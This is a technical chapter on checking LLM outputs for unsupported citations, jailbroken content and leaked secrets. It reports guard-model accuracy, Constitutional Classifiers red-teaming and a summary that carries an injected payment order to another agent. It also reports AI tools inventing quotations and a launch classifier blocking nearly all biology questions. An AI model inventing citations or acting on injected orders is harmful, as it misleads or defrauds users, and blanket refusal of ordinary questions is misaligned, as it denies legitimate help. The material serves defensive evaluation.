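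The check first splits the answer into claims that can be true or false on their own. This answer claims that the tribunal ordered the landlord to return the deposit, and that it did so because the landlord had acted in bad faith. The second claim has to name the landlord because "he" would be unclear on its own. The first claim is true, so a judge that reads the whole sentence at once may accept the second as well.

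The check then pairs each claim with the passage it relies on. The label R2 leads to the decision, but in ordinary prose one citation often covers several sentences. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI research agents, prompts its judge to assume that neighbouring sentences can share citations. The length of the passage also matters, because if the software cuts the decision into pieces and one piece begins at "the landlord had acted in bad faith", that piece on its own supports the false claim.

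**Matching quotations.** Code can search the source for quoted words without using a model. It should ignore differences in line breaks, hyphens and quotation mark style, but it shouldn't accept a near match on the words themselves, because leaving out "not" reverses the meaning. It should also search only the cited source, since a real quotation can be credited to the wrong person. A footnote in the Illinois motion attributed a quotation to *Thompson v. Gordon* that isn't in that case, and this search would have caught it. It would also have caught the false quotations in Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*. The book contained several invented and misattributed quotations supplied by ChatGPT and Claude, according to the OECD's *Nonfiction Book on AI Contains Fabricated Quotes Generated by AI Tools* (2026). In the tribunal example, the search finds the quoted words and the answer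 passes.

**Testing for entailment.** A passage *entails* a claim if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. A judging model receives one passage and one claim and decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it. The tribunal's decision supports the first claim but contradicts the second, because the tribunal gave a missed deadline as its reason and wasn't persuaded of bad faith.

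A source that entails a claim may still be poor authority for it. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight faulty uses of authority in one motion, including cases from the wrong jurisdiction. Such a case may fully support the lawyer's claim and pass every step above.

### The support checks in NeMo Guardrails

NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* describes three ways to test an answer against retrieved documents. The simplest asks a general language model whether the evidence entails the answer, yes or no. The software converts the reply to a score between 0 and 1 and blocks the answer if the score is below 0.5. It uses a number only for consistency with other checks that give finer scores. Yes presumably becomes 1 and no becomes 0, in which case moving the cut-off wouldn't make the check stricter. If the model runs out of tokens, the check returns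 0 and blocks the answer. NVIDIA's general self-check on outputs also blocks the answer when this happens.

NVIDIA suggests a purpose-built model for developers whose general model doesn't follow the prompt reliably. AlignScore, from 2023, scores how consistent an answer is with the documents. It is based on RoBERTa, a model that processes text but doesn't generate it. Patronus AI's Lynx is a language model for detecting hallucinations in answers based on retrieved documents. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

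The prompted check compares the whole answer with all the retrieved passages together. If only document R5 supports a claim and the answer credits it to R2, the check will probably pass it, because R5 is among the passages. A developer who wants a verdict on each citation has to add a step that splits the answer into claims and pairs each one with the passage it cites. The check also runs only when the application turns it on for a particular message, which avoids needless checks on small talk but makes it easy to miss a message that needs checking.

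### How accurate the judges are

AlignScore has had several successors. MiniCheck, from 2024, showed that a small model trained on artificial examples could match GPT-4 at this task. In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which answer a fixed question with a probability instead of writing text. Hobbs and Hinson report that these models hold the top five places on LLM-AggreFact, the main public leaderboard.

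LLM-AggreFact has 29,320 test claims in 11 datasets, each with a source text and a human label. It measures balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. The best published average in November 2026 was 79.45%, for a decision model called nimble-v4-max. GauntletScore, which combines two decision models and a general frontier model, scored 79.51%. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, but they don't claim a real lead, since the uncertainty in their score spans about two points.

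They also ran each component alone on 2,992 of the claims. The values in the precision column come from applying the earlier formula to their rates, using 16% as the share of unsupported claims, which is close to Jeong's higher estimate.

| Checker | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision at 16% base rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Decision model A | 67.8% | 10.5% | 55% |
| Decision model B | 66.6% | 11.0% | 54% |
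| General frontier model | 79.5% | 20.3% | 43% |
| GauntletScore | 77.5% | 17.5% | 46% |

The decision models miss about a third of unsupported claims. The frontier model misses a fifth but wrongly flags twice as many sound ones. False flags add up over an answer, as they do over a paper's references. If errors are independent, decision model A has about a two in three chance of flagging at least one of ten sound claims. A score for a whole text can also make a writer look much worse than a score per citation would. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes a test in which 20% of the sections written by OpenAI's o3-mini initially passed. A section passed only if every citation in it was faithful, so the share of sound citations may have been far higher than 20%.

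Some results were much weaker than the averages. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to questions written by experts and probably the closest of the 11 sets to a chatbot's cited answers, GauntletScore and the six best published systems all scored between 59% and 61%. On long news articles with summaries of several sentences, decision model A caught only 21 of 57 unsupported summaries, while GauntletScore caught 33. GauntletScore was right on 15 summaries that model A got wrong, in eight cases because it read the summary one sentence at a time and found a single wrong detail. That is good evidence for splitting an answer into claims, though 57 summaries is a small sample. GauntletScore was too strict on claims from Wikipedia, where it accepted 71% of the supported ones, compared with 88% for model A. The supported claims it rejected were often fair paraphrases.

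The choice of judge can also change how many citations appear to be unsupported. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five judges over the same answers from AI research agents. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. On 208 pairs of claims and passages with human labels, the most lenient judge accepted 90% of the supported claims but caught only 54% of the unsupported ones. The strictest caught 97% of the unsupported claims but accepted 25% of the supported ones. The judges mostly agreed about which citations were sound but not about which to flag. On a scale where 1 means identical flags, agreement between pairs of judges was 0.27 to 0.30.

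The five judges included GPT-4o and some small older models, so newer judges may agree more closely. A figure for unsupported citations still means little without the name of the judge that produced it. Developers should test any judge on human-labelled examples from their application's subject area.

### Comparing answers when there is no source

If the application has retrieved no documents, an entailment judge has nothing to compare the answer with. NeMo Guardrails' hallucination check, a variation on the 2023 method SelfCheckGPT, instead compares the answer with two more answers from the same model.

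The idea is that a model will keep giving the same answer if it has learned a fact, but will give different answers if it is guessing. Suppose each of two new answers has a probability $p$ of repeating the original claim, and one disagreement is enough for a flag. The claim then passes with probability $p^2$. An invented claim that the model repeats 30% of the time passes 9% of the time, but one that it repeats 95% of the time passes 90% of the time. The same formula applies to true claims. The check measures how consistently the model gives an answer, and a model can consistently give a false one, for instance because a misconception was common in its training data.

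In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much harder errors are to detect when a model repeats them. They collected wrong answers to trivia and science questions and asked the model each question 15 more times. If all 15 answers meant the same as the original, they called the error self-consistent. They then tested a detector that scores how much the answers vary. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer gets a more suspicious score than a random right one. The detector's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Taking more samples won't help much with self-consistent errors, since the first 15 showed no variation.

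Larger models made fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. The largest model that Tan and colleagues tested had 72 billion parameters. If the pattern holds for current models, this kind of check will become less useful as models improve, because it will miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

Asking a different model works better than asking the same one again. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. SAC3, a later method that *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes, both rephrases the question and compares answers from different models. To save money, *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) proposes calling the second model only when the first model's answers are partly consistent. But a fabrication that the first model repeats every time counts as fully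 consistent, so it never reaches the second model.

None of these methods can check whether a cited source supports the claim. If a model misreads *Barry* the same way three times, its answers agree but the citation is still wrong. It is better to retrieve the source whenever possible and compare answers only for claims that have no source.

### Paywalled sources and claims with several sources

Many scholarly articles are behind a paywall, so a check may have access only to the abstract or title. An abstract is enough to expose some faults. *MagTrace* (2026) compares ways of using AI to find reports of magnetic order in the physics literature. When the model answered from memory, the abstract contradicted the claim in 21 of the 122 citations that had a readable abstract (17%). The rate was 5% with a single search and 7% with a full search agent. But many of the papers the model cited from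 memory had no readable abstract, so the 17% may not be representative.

An abstract that doesn't mention the claim proves little, since the evidence may be elsewhere in the paper, and a title proves even less. *AstaBench* nevertheless instructs its judge to count a source as supporting if only the title is available and it suggests that the source is relevant. That judge would probably reject the eye study in Jeong's example, but it would accept a paper on the right subject that found the opposite. It's safer to report "source not read" as a separate verdict and to record whether the judge read the full text, the abstract or only the title. If the developer or the user has a subscription, the check can use the full text.

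A claim that rests on several sources can't always be checked against one source at a time. Suppose an answer says that rents rose in Leeds and fell in York, and cites one report for each city. A judge that tests the whole sentence against each report separately will find that neither supports it. Splitting the sentence into two claims solves this problem, but the judge has to read passages from both reports together to check a claim such as "rents rose faster in Leeds than in York". The *AstaBench* prompt has the judge identify which citations support the claim and which don't, and decide whether the citations as a group support it fully.

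Joining passages gives the judge a longer text, and checkers tend to do worse on long texts. Decision model A's balanced accuracy fell from 80% on sources under 200 words to 75% on those of 800 words or more. The figures from LLM-AggreFact also don't measure how well a checker weighs sources that disagree. GauntletScore has a function for that, but Hobbs and Hinson switched it off for the test because the benchmark supplies the text for each claim. A claim like "most studies find that rents are rising" is even harder to check. Three real studies that each find rising rents don't establish what most studies find, so the verdict should be "not supported" unless one of the cited sources is a review that says most do.

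## Recognising text produced by a successful jailbreak

A check for jailbroken text has to judge the answer against a policy, because it has no catalogue to search and no source to compare the answer with. What it should look for depends on what "jailbroken" means, and people use the word for three kinds of output.

### Three kinds of jailbroken output

Some jailbroken answers contain content that the policy forbids, such as the working lock instructions in the pupil's bedtime story. These are the answers that do damage, so an output check should block them whatever form they take.

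Other answers sound jailbroken but are harmless. For example, the model might say that its rules no longer apply, perhaps in the voice of an invented character, and then give a recipe for lentil soup. The statement about rules may embarrass the company, but most services could deliver the answer and log the conversation. The log is useful because the statement suggests that someone is testing the model's limits, and a later answer may be worse.

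People also call text jailbroken when it contains instructions to the next model that reads it. Suppose one assistant summarises a supplier's e-mail for a second assistant that pays bills, and the summary includes an order to pay at once. A person would probably ignore the order, but the second assistant might act on it. An application should block or remove such text when another model will act on the output. It can usually leave the text alone when the reader is a person, who may have asked for an example for a security course. An order to pay a bill isn't harmful in itself, so detectors of harmful content will probably miss it, and the application needs a separate check.

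An eager opening such as "Sure, here is how" is weak evidence that an answer is harmful, because models open harmless answers the same way. An assumed persona is also weak evidence, because many users ask the model to play a pirate or a Victorian butler. An answer that refuses in its first sentence can still be harmful. Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) describe an output guard from the company Astroware AI in *HaloGuard 2.0*. About 7% of the 478,532 answers in its main training set partly refuse and partly comply. If such an answer goes on to give a forbidden procedure, they label it unsafe from the point where the procedure begins.

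### Keyword lists and prompted judges

A keyword list flags any answer that contains a listed word. It takes almost no compute, but many listed words have innocent meanings. Lenin and colleagues found that even a trained guard flagged "coke" the drink, "shoot" in photography and "kill the lights". A keyword list can't do better, because it ignores context. It also misses harmful instructions written in everyday language.

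A prompted judge is a general language model that checks the answer. Two public examples are NVIDIA's self-check and the British government's chatbot. According to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the chatbot makes a second call to a language model, which tests the answer against numbered rules. The judge returns `False | None` if the answer breaks none of them, and something like `True | "3, 4"` if it breaks rules 3 and 4. The application then converts the numbers to meaningful names. The rules are in a private repository, but the documentation lists personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric among the things they exclude.

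GOV.UK Chat tests the user's question for jailbreak attempts separately, so the output check only has to test whether the answer breaks a rule, not whether a jailbreak took place. That seems the right test, because illegal advice is a fault whether or not a user tricked the model into giving it.

The wording of the rules can greatly affect a check's accuracy. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe the check that Uber runs on its assistants. They measured how often a judging model correctly allowed or blocked a message when given different descriptions of what an assistant is for. With only a list of forbidden things, the model was right 71.2% of the time. With only a general description, it was right 85.7% of the time. With a list of what the assistant is meant to do, revised once after they studied the model's mistakes, it was right 95.9% of the time, and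 the share of legitimate messages it wrongly blocked stayed at about 3.7%.

Most of the improvement came from harmless messages that were outside the assistant's job. The general description already caught 92.6% of the adversarial messages. The results also pool users' messages with assistants' answers, most of the messages are synthetic, and the correct labels come from the same list that Pal and colleagues gave the judge. Still, a list of permitted tasks is a good idea for a service with a narrow purpose. Explaining locks is outside a ride-booking assistant's job, so the judge can flag the explanation without assessing how dangerous it is.

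As with fact-checking, NVIDIA suggests a purpose-built model where a prompted judge proves unreliable.

### How accurate guard models are on answers

A guard model is a language model that its developers have trained to classify prompts or answers as allowed or forbidden. Published results usually give an F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and detection rate $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Developers often emphasise a guard's scores on prompts, which are weak evidence of how well it checks outputs. The table gives scores on both prompts and outputs, taken from Lenin and colleagues and from *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Scores are out of 100, and the number after each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

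| Guard model | Prompts, Lenin and colleagues | Answers, Lenin and colleagues | Prompts, Liu and colleagues | Answers, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 (8) | 79.4 | 70.5 | 68.8 | 65.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12) | 75.9 | 68.9 | 65.5 | 64.4 |
| WildGuard (7) | 85.8 | 81.4 | 77.8 | 77.9 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen (7) | 87.0 | 72.9 | – | – |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (20) | 88.1 | 80.9 | – | – |
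| Shieldstral (3) | 88.9 | 82.5 | – | – |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict (8) | 86.2 | 83.6 | 76.5 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, loose (8) | – | – | 83.7 | 79.1 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 (0.8) | – | 83.6 | – | – |
| REALGUARD (8) | – | – | 82.8 | 81.6 |

The prompt and answer scores come from different mixes of test sets, so the gap between them is only a rough guide. Three test sets label both prompts and answers, which allows a closer comparison. On one of them, WildGuardTest, Astroware's guard for prompts scored 95.9 and its guard for answers scored 71.9. The gaps on the other two were 2.3 and 4.4 points.

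A single setting can make a large difference to Qwen3Guard's results. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a middle category for controversial text, which strict mode counts as unsafe and loose mode counts as safe. In the figures from Liu and colleagues, strict mode is better for answers and loose mode for prompts, so a developer who checks both should choose the mode separately for each.

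A classifier with an F1 score in the low eighties can still raise many false alarms. On six test sets, in which nearly half the answers were harmful, HaloGuard 2.0 detected 80.5% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 14.3% of the harmless ones. If only 1% of answers were harmful, the same rates would mean that only about 5% of flagged answers were harmful. That share would probably be higher in real use, because the harmless answers in these tests often concern sensitive subjects and most ordinary traffic doesn't. But the false-positive rate ranged from 0% on one test set to 27% on another, so developers can't infer their own rate from a published average.

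Not all of a guard model's apparent errors are real mistakes. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors by an intermediate version of their model and attributed 19.4% to wrong benchmark labels and 18.1% to disagreement about the policy, with some overlap. A perfect score on these benchmarks would therefore require matching some incorrect labels.

Other problems inflate the scores. Lenin and colleagues set their guard's thresholds on the same six test sets and based its corrective training partly on its errors there. When they chose the thresholds on half of each set and tested on the other half, the score was still 83.3, but the guard kept any advantage from the corrective training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) covers ten open guard models and reports a 57.2% drop in performance on new prompts from outside public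 benchmarks. One possible reason is that the guards' training data included the benchmarks. That test used prompts, but there is no obvious reason why checks on answers would avoid the same problem.

Some guards write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which takes time and doesn't clearly make them better at judging answers. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, GuardReasoner, which works this way, scored 81.0 on answers and took 792 milliseconds, while Qwen3Guard-Gen in strict mode scored 81.3 in 64 milliseconds. REALGUARD reasons in internal numerical states, and a second model writes an explanation only when someone wants one. Explanations can help a reviewer, but Liu and colleagues warn that a fluent explanation can support a wrong verdict.

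### Judging the answer in its conversation

Suppose an answer reads, in full, "Yes, but the second one works faster." The user may have asked about two glues or two poisons, and a check that receives only the answer can't determine which. If it labels the answer safe, it misses the harm whenever the question was about poisons.

Giving the detector the conversation creates a different risk, that it will judge the prompt and ignore the answer. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, but one turns harmful partway through and the other stays safe. The first version of their guard flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe answer. A guard that used the answers would presumably make that mistake in a few pairs, so this one seems to have decided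 from the prompt. On the harmful answers, it typically raised the flag 40 tokens before the harm began.

This happens because about 98% of the harmful answers in the training data were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well in training without learning to find where the harm starts. A guard with this fault is effectively a second input check. It fails when an innocent question gets a harmful answer or a harmful-sounding question gets a safe one, which are the cases that most need an output check.

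Lenin and colleagues first tried relabelling 19,033 borderline answers as safe. This halved the false-positive rate but lowered the detection rate by 17 points, apparently because the guard learned to treat whole topics as safe. They got better results by training a copy of the guard on a further 106,043 answers, in which every safe answer was paired with a harmful one to the same prompt, and averaging the copy's weights with the original's. False positives on the six test sets fell from 1,465 to 912, and the average F1 score rose from 72.8 to 83.6.

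### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Anthropic's classifiers cover a much narrower range of harm than the open guards, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its researchers have tested them against people paid to break them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which starts with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted content. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted but acquiring restricted chemicals is not. A language model writes example prompts and answers for each category, and the developers train the classifiers on them. One classifier judges the user's prompt, and another judges only the answer.

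Red-teamers (people making organised attempts to break the system) looked for a *universal jailbreak*, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions in a field. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, none of them got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. However, they were testing a prototype that refused far too many requests. A later version refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

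### Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published the successor in January 2026. They changed the design in three steps.

They began by replacing the separate classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which judges the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It scores the prompt, then keeps scoring as the model writes. Judging both together makes it harder to hide harm by splitting it between question and answer, but the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair.

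To reduce computation, they put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. It screens all traffic and passes on about 10%. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

The last step replaced the small classifier with a *probe*. As a language model writes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to estimate the probability of harm:

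$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b).$$

Here $\psi_t$ contains the activations at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are the learned weights and offset, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. The probe needs little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

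Training a probe is difficult because each exchange has a single label, and a harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give harmless openings high scores. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the probe's raw score over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, and weight each position's error in proportion to $e^{\bar z_t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how sharply the weighting favours high scores. A low score on the harmless opening of a harmful exchange therefore adds almost nothing to the training loss, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

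On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe did nearly as well as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two made fairly different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the verdict depends on a weighted sum of their scores (55% probe, 45% classifier). Only a developer with access to a model's activations can build such a probe, which rules it out for most applications that call another company's model.

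The table compares the four designs. A "high-risk" jailbreak got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Added computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers, as in 2025 | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
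| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth as much computing as the exchange classifier, which uses the most of the four. It uses about one twenty-ninth as much as the 2025 design. Some of that reduction comes from newer models and better engineering, since updating the classifier alone cut computing to a third. Anthropic estimates that the final system uses roughly 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

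The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. The system ran in the background, so these are refusals it would have made. Anthropic calls the figure a refusal rate on harmless queries, while Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries. The two rates are probably close because nearly all traffic is harmless. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but this compares results from different periods and different versions. Cunningham and colleagues' rebuild of the 2025 design refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about 32%. Two of the designs in the table had lower refusal rates than the final one.

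### What the red-teaming showed

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours of work, but no universal jailbreak. This is good evidence that skilled people working for a reward of up to $35,000 find the system hard to break.

It is much weaker evidence that the final system is harder to break than the earlier designs. If each attempt were as likely to succeed as one against the two-stage cascade, there would be a 48% chance of finding at most one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. Even at the 2025 design's rate, the chance would be about 12%. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the rewards, the protected model and half of the questions between the first campaigns and the last.

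Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but outside experts later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The same could happen to the final system. The tests also covered only questions about weapons of mass destruction, so they don't show how well the design would work for other topics, such as fraud or self-harm.

### False alarms on legitimate work

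False alarms matter most to people whose ordinary work involves dangerous subjects. Lenin and colleagues mention a nurse who needs to know overdose thresholds, a security engineer who has to understand an exploit to patch it, and a historian of chemical attacks in the First World War. A harmful answer might use the same vocabulary as the answers these people need, and differ mostly in giving enough specific detail to cause harm. That test isn't enough for the nurse, who needs an exact dose, so the policy has to specify which clinical details it allows.

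The amount of usable detail also matters more than the form in fiction and quotation. The burglar's story should pass if it says only that he worked at the lock until it gave, but not if a reader could follow it to open a real lock, even if the steps are in quotation marks. Abusive language is different because the words themselves are the fault, and quoting them can be proper. NVIDIA's longer sample prompt makes no exception for quotation. It forbids offensive language and requires answers to be "non-controversial", so a judge that applied it strictly would block a history lesson that quotes a racist speech. However, NVIDIA tells developers to treat its prompts only as a starting point.

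Anthropic accepted a high rate of false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5. The model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, so Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries at launch and passed them to a less capable model. A writer for Understanding AI set off the filter the day after the launch by asking "What is protein?" (*Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*).

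Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) reports that an update reduced these biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's own testing. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. Users should now get normal answers about lab results, symptoms and school biology. The classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, along with a margin of requests that are very likely harmless, so professional biologists will benefit less.

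The 85% is a relative reduction in switches, which include correct ones, so it doesn't give the classifier's false-positive rate before or after the update. It also covers flags on both requests and answers. More importantly, Anthropic gives no detection rate for the new classifier, saying only that it verified the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. A company can reduce false alarms by making a classifier better at telling harmful content from harmless content, or by making it more lenient. Anthropic says it did the former, and the rewritten constitution makes that plausible, but outsiders would need the detection rates before and after the update to confirm it.

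## Finding leaked secrets and personal data

A guard model classifies an answer by what it would help someone do. Whether a secret has leaked depends instead on who receives it, so the same string can be harmless in one conversation and a serious leak in another.

### How secrets get into an answer

Unless it guesses correctly, a model can reveal only what it has read in the conversation or learned in training. A password may enter the conversation when a developer puts it in the system prompt, the application retrieves a file containing it, a tool returns it, or the user pastes it in. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) covers most of these routes and adds that an agent's conversation history, execution logs and messages to other agents can each hold another copy.

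Secrets can also leak through tool results, which are easy to overlook. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen (2026) examined 17,022 skills (add-ons that give an agent a new ability) from a public marketplace. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities. While looking for a bug, a developer adds a line that prints a key, and the agent software feeds whatever the program prints into the model's context. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) describes a similar problem in MCP servers, which connect models to tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Of 10,655 servers, 1,317 (12.4%) showed a risk of leaking private information.

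Some agents have apparently published API keys. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports a scan of posts and comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that found 572 strings matching API-key patterns, from 101 agents. At least one had the format of an Anthropic key. The scan didn't establish that any of them worked, so some may be placeholders or fakes. It also found 6,128 matches for system prompts, but that count is even weaker evidence of leaks because it includes posts that only mention a configuration file by name.

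The best protection is to keep keys out of the model's context. The application can hold them in a vault and add the right one when a tool runs. The output check then only has to catch keys that get into the context by accident.

### When repeating a string is a fault

If a customer types her address, a courier's assistant can confirm delivery to it without leaking anything, but giving the same address to another customer would be a leak. The two answers may be identical, so the check must take into account where the address came from. One simple method is to search the user's own messages for each item the detector flags and let the item through if it appears there. A judge that is given only the rules can't do this. NVIDIA's longer sample prompt forbids any personal information in an answer, so a judge that applied it literally would block the courier's confirmation.

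This exemption shouldn't cover the company's own secrets. Otherwise a user could ask "Is the admin password bluebird7?", and the answer "Yes, it's bluebird7" would pass because the user had typed the string first. (A plain "Yes" would also confirm the guess, and it contains nothing to match.)

For a retrieved file, the test is whether this user has permission to open it. Even then, the answer may not need everything in the file. A question about a patient's dose may require his weight but not his phone number, and *PII-Bench* (2025) tests whether systems can separate personal data that a query needs from data that it doesn't. ("PII" stands for personally identifiable information.)

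Public information causes many false alarms. In *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026), a language model searched data behind links from text messages and flagged 1,958 items, but reviewers confirmed only 148. Most of the errors were public details such as company phone numbers, even though the model had instructions to ignore them.

### Known strings and planted markers

The detector that takes the least compute is a search for known secrets, such as the password "bluebird7". It rarely raises a false alarm unless the password is an ordinary word. If the password is "sunflower", for example, the check will block any gardening advice that contains the word.

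A thief could steal a list of live secrets, so the developer can instead store a hash (a one-way fingerprint) of each one. The check then hashes every stretch of output that is the same length as a secret and looks for a match. This protects long random keys, but a thief could still recover a weak password such as "bluebird7" by hashing common passwords until one matched.

The same search can detect copied documents. The developer puts a random marker string in the system prompt or a confidential file, and any answer that contains the marker almost certainly includes text copied from around it. Using a different marker in each file also shows which one leaked. But the search misses a leak if the user asks the model to leave out the marker, or if the model quotes only a passage without it. Exact matching also fails if the answer puts spaces between the characters, or if streamed text is checked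 in pieces and a secret is split between two of them.

### Patterns and checksums

A pattern can find keys that nobody has put on a list. Developers usually write the pattern as a regular expression, which can specify a key's prefix (such as `sk_live_` for the payment company Stripe), permitted characters and length.

A pattern used to detect leaked secrets has to match the secret itself. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* includes a demonstration rule that searches for words such as "password" and "token". The rule blocks "Here is my password for the system", which doesn't reveal a password, and it would let the password "bluebird7" through in "Log in with bluebird7".

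The pattern also has to recognise where a key ends. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) describes a test of Gitleaks, an open-source scanner, that changed only the character after the key. Gitleaks missed the key for eight of 16 characters that commonly follow keys in source code. A chatbot may put a full stop, a bracket or a quotation mark after a key, so a developer should test those characters too.

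Some types of number have a checksum, which can rule out strings that only look right. Card numbers use the Luhn test, which doubles every second digit starting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

In 4111 1111 1111 1111, the doubled digits are the 4, which becomes 8, and seven of the 1s, which become 14 in total. The other eight 1s add 8, so the sum is $8 + 14 + 8 = 30$, and the number passes. Changing the last digit to 2 makes the sum 31, and it fails.

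About one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes the check, so it removes about 90% of false alarms from order numbers and similar numbers. It can't show that a card exists. The number above, for example, is a standard test number that isn't linked to a real account.

Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, rely on context first. Their detector should flag 1234-5678-9012-3456 after "My credit card number is", even though it fails the Luhn checksum, but ignore the same number after "Your order number is". They leave checksums to a later step, in part because a partially masked number may still be worth reviewing in some applications.

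### Entropy

Some keys have no prefix or checksum, but they do look random. Scanners measure this with Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the string taken up by character $i$. The result is in bits per character and is higher when a string uses many different characters about equally often.

In "bluebird7", the letter b appears twice and seven other characters appear once each:

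$$H = \tfrac{2}{9}\log_2\tfrac{9}{2} + 7\cdot\tfrac{1}{9}\log_2 9 \approx 0.48 + 2.47 = 2.95.$$

Now take a commit hash, the identifier that the version-control system Git gives to a saved change. This one is invented:

`9f2c4e7ab1d80536fa1c7e92d4b8360e5fc1a7d2`

It has 40 characters drawn from 16 symbols. Eight of the symbols appear twice and eight appear three times:

$$H = 8\cdot\tfrac{2}{40}\log_2 20 + 8\cdot\tfrac{3}{40}\log_2\tfrac{40}{3} \approx 1.73 + 2.24 = 3.97.$$

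With a cut-off of 3.5 bits, the scanner flags the harmless hash and misses the password. Moving the cut-off won't solve this, because a random key written in the same 16 symbols has the same kind of distribution as the hash, so entropy can't separate them. A string of 11 characters can't score above $\log_2 11$, or 3.46, so the scanner would miss every password of that length or shorter, however random. The formula also ignores the order of characters, so "abcdefghijklmnop" scores a full 4 bits.

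High entropy is most useful as a reason to check the surrounding text. A long random string is probably harmless after "commit" but probably a secret after "api_key =".

### Names and live keys

A person's name has no prefix, checksum or unusual entropy to search for, so a check can use *named-entity recognition*, in which a trained model labels names, places and similar items based on the words around them. Presidio, an open-source framework that Microsoft originally developed, combines such a model with patterns for things like e-mail addresses and card numbers. This takes more compute than pattern matching alone but doesn't need a large language model.

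The slowest check is to test whether a key is live. The application uses the key to send a harmless read-only request to the issuer's service and sees whether the service accepts it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which only 2,117 were valid. A live-key check would have removed about 91% of the flags on those files.

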